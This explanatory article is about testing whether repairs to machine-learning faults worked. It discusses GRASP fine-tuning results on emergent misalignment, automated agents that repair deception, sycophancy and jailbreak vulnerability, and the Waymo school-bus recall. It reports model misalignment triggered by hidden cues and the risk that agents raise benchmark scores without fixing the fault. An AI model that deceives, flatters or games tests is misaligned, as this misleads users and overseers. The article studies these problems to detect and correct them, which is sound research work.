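| Training data | Unwanted trait, ordinary training | Unwanted trait, GRASP | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, GRASP |
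|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% misaligned | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 13.7-point shift to the right | 6.1-point shift | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

Many of the misaligned answers after training on insecure code were also incoherent. Excluding those, the misalignment rate was 4.0% for ordinary training and still zero for GRASP. In the financial test, both kinds of fine-tuning made the model's advice worse than the original model's, which had scored 1.69, but GRASP produced better advice than ordinary fine-tuning.

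GRASP also prevented misalignment better during longer training than a version that used labelled examples to find the unwanted direction. With that version, the misalignment rate was 1.0% after one pass through the insecure code and 9.8% after two. With GRASP, it was zero after two passes and after three.

The answers to questions about unrelated topics show that the repair extended well beyond the training examples, but these main tests did not include reminders of the training data. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data also did well on general questions, then gave misaligned answers when instructed to use a code format. A developer would need to test GRASP in the same way before concluding that it removed the trait rather than confining it to certain situations.

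With failure data, GRASP could also block the intended correction. If all the failures require the same simple correction, such as ignoring the background, that correction could be the strongest pattern in the weight changes, which GRASP removes. The developer therefore has to check what the pattern represents before removing it.

### Automated searches for a repair

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to repair faults in language models by trial and error. The agents propose training methods and data, train a model, measure the results on several safety benchmarks and try again. They must also preserve the model's general abilities. The study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

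The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten faults. For deception, their methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic, while methods from experienced human researchers closed 20%. If the original model had been deceptive in 40% of test cases, the agents' methods would reduce that to 6% and the human researchers' methods to 32%. The comparison favoured the agents because they could improve their methods after seeing the results, whereas the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method and could not revise it after a test.

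An agent that repeatedly trains for the same benchmarks could find a method that raises the scores without correcting the fault. The study therefore also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke the fault, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods worked in all three tests. The longer conversations are especially useful because they can reveal faults that don't appear in response to a single question. But these conversations still might not include the cue that triggers a fault, such as a fishing trip.

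*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents another automated system, developed for safety fine-tuning, that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Both systems depend on a test that can detect the fault. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so an agent working only from the company's release tests would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

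## How can one tell whether the fault has gone?

A retrained model that correctly classifies the failures it was trained on may still use the old shortcut, or it may have learned a new one. Suppose the original cow and camel classifier always went by the background, and a developer retrained it on its failures. Most camels in the photographs wear a saddle and most cows don't, so going by the saddle gives the right answer 90% of the time on any background. The table compares the original model with four models that retraining could produce. "New failures" are photographs the original model got wrong and the developer kept out of the training data.

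| Model | Accuracy on training failures | Accuracy on new failures | Accuracy on ordinary field photographs | Worst group by background | Answers changed by swapping the background | Answers changed by adding or removing a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, follows the background | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Has memorised the training failures | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
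| Has learned the opposite rule | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the saddle | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Recognises the animal's shape | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The developer wants the last model, but it doesn't score best in any of the first three columns, so it takes several tests to identify it.

### Failures kept out of training

Testing the model on new failures shows whether it has only memorised the old ones. The developer has to divide the log carefully, because a car that records ten frames a second produces hundreds of nearly identical pictures of a single encounter. If some of them go into training and others into the test, a model can pass the test by remembering them. It is safer to keep every picture of an event on the same side of the split, and preferably every picture from the same day and place.

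The original model scores zero on these failure photographs by definition, so almost any retrained model will look like an improvement. It is fairer to compare the retrained model with a second copy of the original, retrained on the same number of ordinary new examples. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, retraining on ordinary new examples produced most of the gain.

A good score on new failures also doesn't rule out the opposite rule, so the test should include ordinary photographs too.

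### The same case with only the cue changed

The most direct test is to change only the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Zhang and colleagues measured shortcut sensitivity this way, using a patch they could add or remove. For the animal classifier, the developer would cut the cow out of its picture and put it on a sand background.

Editing a picture can change a model's answer for reasons other than the new background, such as a visible outline where the cow meets it. Suppose the developer replaces the grass in 200 photographs with another background and 30 answers change. To see how many of those changes come from the editing itself, the developer can replace the grass in the same photographs with different grass. If 20 answers still change, the new background probably explains only about 10 of the 30.

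The direction of the change also matters. A model that changes its answer from "cow" to "camel" when a cow is put on sand still associates sand with camels, while one that changes its answer from "camel" to "cow" when a camel is put on sand has learned to associate sand with cows instead. The developer therefore needs edited pictures of both animals.

This test works only for a cue that the developer has thought of and can change separately. The result applies only to the version of the cue tested, such as one particular phrase.

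### Worst-group accuracy and new places

Worst-group accuracy uses unedited photographs that someone has sorted by animal and background. The most informative comparison is between backgrounds for the same animal. If a model recognises 97% of cows on grass and 75% of cows on sand, the background may still be misleading it. But the gap could also arise because people photograph cows on beaches from further away, which would affect even a model that relied only on shape.

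A higher score for the worst group can also come from a general change in the model's answers, as may have happened in Le and colleagues' skin cancer model. The developer should check whether the model got worse on the other class by a similar amount.

The developer has to know the cue to sort the photographs, but not to test the model in a new place. A model that relies on the metal token in chest X-rays, for example, may do worse at a hospital that puts the token somewhere else, even if nobody has noticed it. The developer must not use any of that hospital's data to train the model or to choose between versions.

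In the saddle example, the fourth model passes every test for reliance on the background. But in a region where nobody saddles camels or cows, it would call every animal a cow and get half of them wrong if the two were equally common.

Test images from a new place can also be too similar to the old ones. Cows in another country may stand on grass just as often, so good results there are weak evidence that the model can recognize cows on sand. On the other hand, a drop in accuracy could come from a different camera or breed of cow. The developer should count the counterexamples from the new place, such as cows on sand, before drawing a conclusion either way.

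### Other likely cues

A repair can leave a model relying on a second cue, as it did with UrbanCars, so the developer should repeat the editing test with other features.

Label counts in the new training data and the model's remaining failures can both suggest possible spurious cues to test. For example, if the developer collected most of the cows on sand at one beach resort, parasols may now be correlated with the label "cow". If most of the camels that the model still misses have no saddle, the saddle is worth testing.

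Passing tests for ten cues is evidence only about those ten, and the model may still respond to others. No list of cues is complete, and few would include the fishing trip that triggered GPT-4o's misaligned answers.

### Mistakes that the update adds

Average accuracy can rise while a model starts to fail on cases it used to get right. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) examines such errors across several types of model and dataset. These errors can disrupt other software that depends on the model, such as a program that calls an online image recognition service.

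Retraining can introduce new errors even when the data has not shifted, because training involves chance. A developer can measure this effect by retraining the original model on its original data from a different random starting point. If the retrained model gets wrong 150 cases that the original got right, and the repaired model gets wrong 160 such cases, the repair itself has probably done little harm.

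Srivastava and colleagues also found that training on large, noisy datasets often led to many more new errors, even when accuracy increased. These errors reflected the bias in the noise. Unreliable labels in a failure log could therefore introduce new errors. For example, if the people who label the log often mistake young camels for cows, the retrained model may start to do so too.

When the fault is a shortcut, however, a good repair will also add errors. In 10,000 field photographs, a repaired model that recognises shape correctly 94% of the time fixes 470 of the original model's 500 mistakes but makes 570 new ones among the other 9,500.

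A rule that an update must not add errors would reject this model. Training with a penalty on new errors, which the researchers' open-source software supports, would also favor keeping the shortcut, because the cases the original model got right are the ones where the shortcut worked.

Examining the new errors is a better test. If the repair has worked, most of the 570 misclassified images should show animals that are far away or half hidden. If many show a cow in plain view on grass, the model may have learned the opposite rule. The developer then has to decide whether fewer mistakes on sand justify more mistakes on grass, which depends on how much harm each kind does.

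### How many cases without a failure are enough?

Developers often judge a repair by whether the failure happens again. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the upper limit with 95% confidence. After 300 encounters without a failure, it is about 1%.

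Most of the 300 encounters may not have tested the fault. If the cue is misleading in only 5% of encounters, about 15 of the 300 were counterexamples. With no failures in 15, the failure rate on counterexamples could still be as high as 18%. That is consistent with an overall failure rate below 1%, because 18% of 5% is 0.9%, so a model that rarely fails overall could still get nearly one in five cows on sand wrong.

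| Counterexamples without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate for counterexamples | Encounters needed if 5% are counterexamples | Encounters needed if 1% are counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 5,980 | 29,900 |

A single failure makes the limit considerably higher. With one failure in 15 counterexamples, it rises from 18% to 28%.

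If a repaired model gets all 15 counterexamples right, that can still show that the repair had some effect. A model that failed on 40% of such cases before the repair would have got all 15 right only about once in 2,000 tries, so the new model is almost certainly better. But if the old model failed on only 10%, it would have got all 15 right about one time in five without any repair.

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. Fifteen photographs of one herd on one beach provide much less information than fifteen from different beaches. The limit is also too optimistic if the developer tried many corrected models and kept the one that happened to have no failures.

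A developer can save time by staging counterexamples or searching for them, since 59 correct results in a row are enough for the 5% limit. But the limit then applies only to cases like the staged ones. If those are clearer or simpler than the cases that come up in real use, the model's failure rate there may be higher.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's driverless cars show how hard it is to judge a fix by whether failures recur. In 2025 and 2026, they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Texas law, for instance, requires drivers to stop and wait when a school bus shows its stop signals.

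The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came from a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus.

#### The recall

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo submitted to NHTSA in December 2025, attributes the fault to an error introduced by a software release dated 20 August and widely deployed in mid-September. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the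 way, and the car drove on. The features were older, but the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars so that the software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions.

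In December, Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

#### What happened after the fix

Much of the evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place.

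Those five violations don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software. But the violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (2026).

One of them happened on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus was flashing red lights and had both stop arms out. The car drove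 past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

This incident looks quite different from the fault in the recall report. The car stopped, then drove on after a person gave a wrong answer. A fix that stopped the software from trying to avoid blocking the bus would not have corrected that answer. The software may have had a problem too, since it relied on a person to determine whether the signals were active. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

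#### The regulator's second look

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix for their school bus violations was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two recalls for other faults, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

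Neither side's figure shows how often the cars now fail. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the nine weeks and 15 in the next fifty, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3. The actual total isn't public. NHTSA marked it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

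Waymo's record since March has a similar gap. A car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case, in September 2025. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. Calculating an upper limit on the failure rate would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle.

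These documents do not establish that the cars relied on a spurious correlation or that Waymo repaired them by retraining. The recall report attributes the fault to a changed prediction method and describes the remedy only as a software update. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and conditions. It said it was reviewing the results, which doesn't mean that it trained a model on them.

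The case shows that the same visible failure can have more than one cause. Suppose that, before a fix, 8 of 10 passings happened because the software tried to get out of the way and 2 because remote staff gave wrong answers. If the fix ended the first problem and the cars then met five times as many buses, there would again be 10 passings, all from wrong answers. Someone who counted only passings would conclude that the fix had done nothing. The count could also fall to zero with the fault still in place, for example if the cars stopped driving during school hours.

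Investigators need the details of each incident to separate the causes. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version, the time of any request for remote help, the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users. With those records, Waymo could rerun an encounter in its simulator and change one thing at a time. For the 12 January incident, Waymo could change the remote assistant's answer to "Yes" and see whether the car stays where it is.
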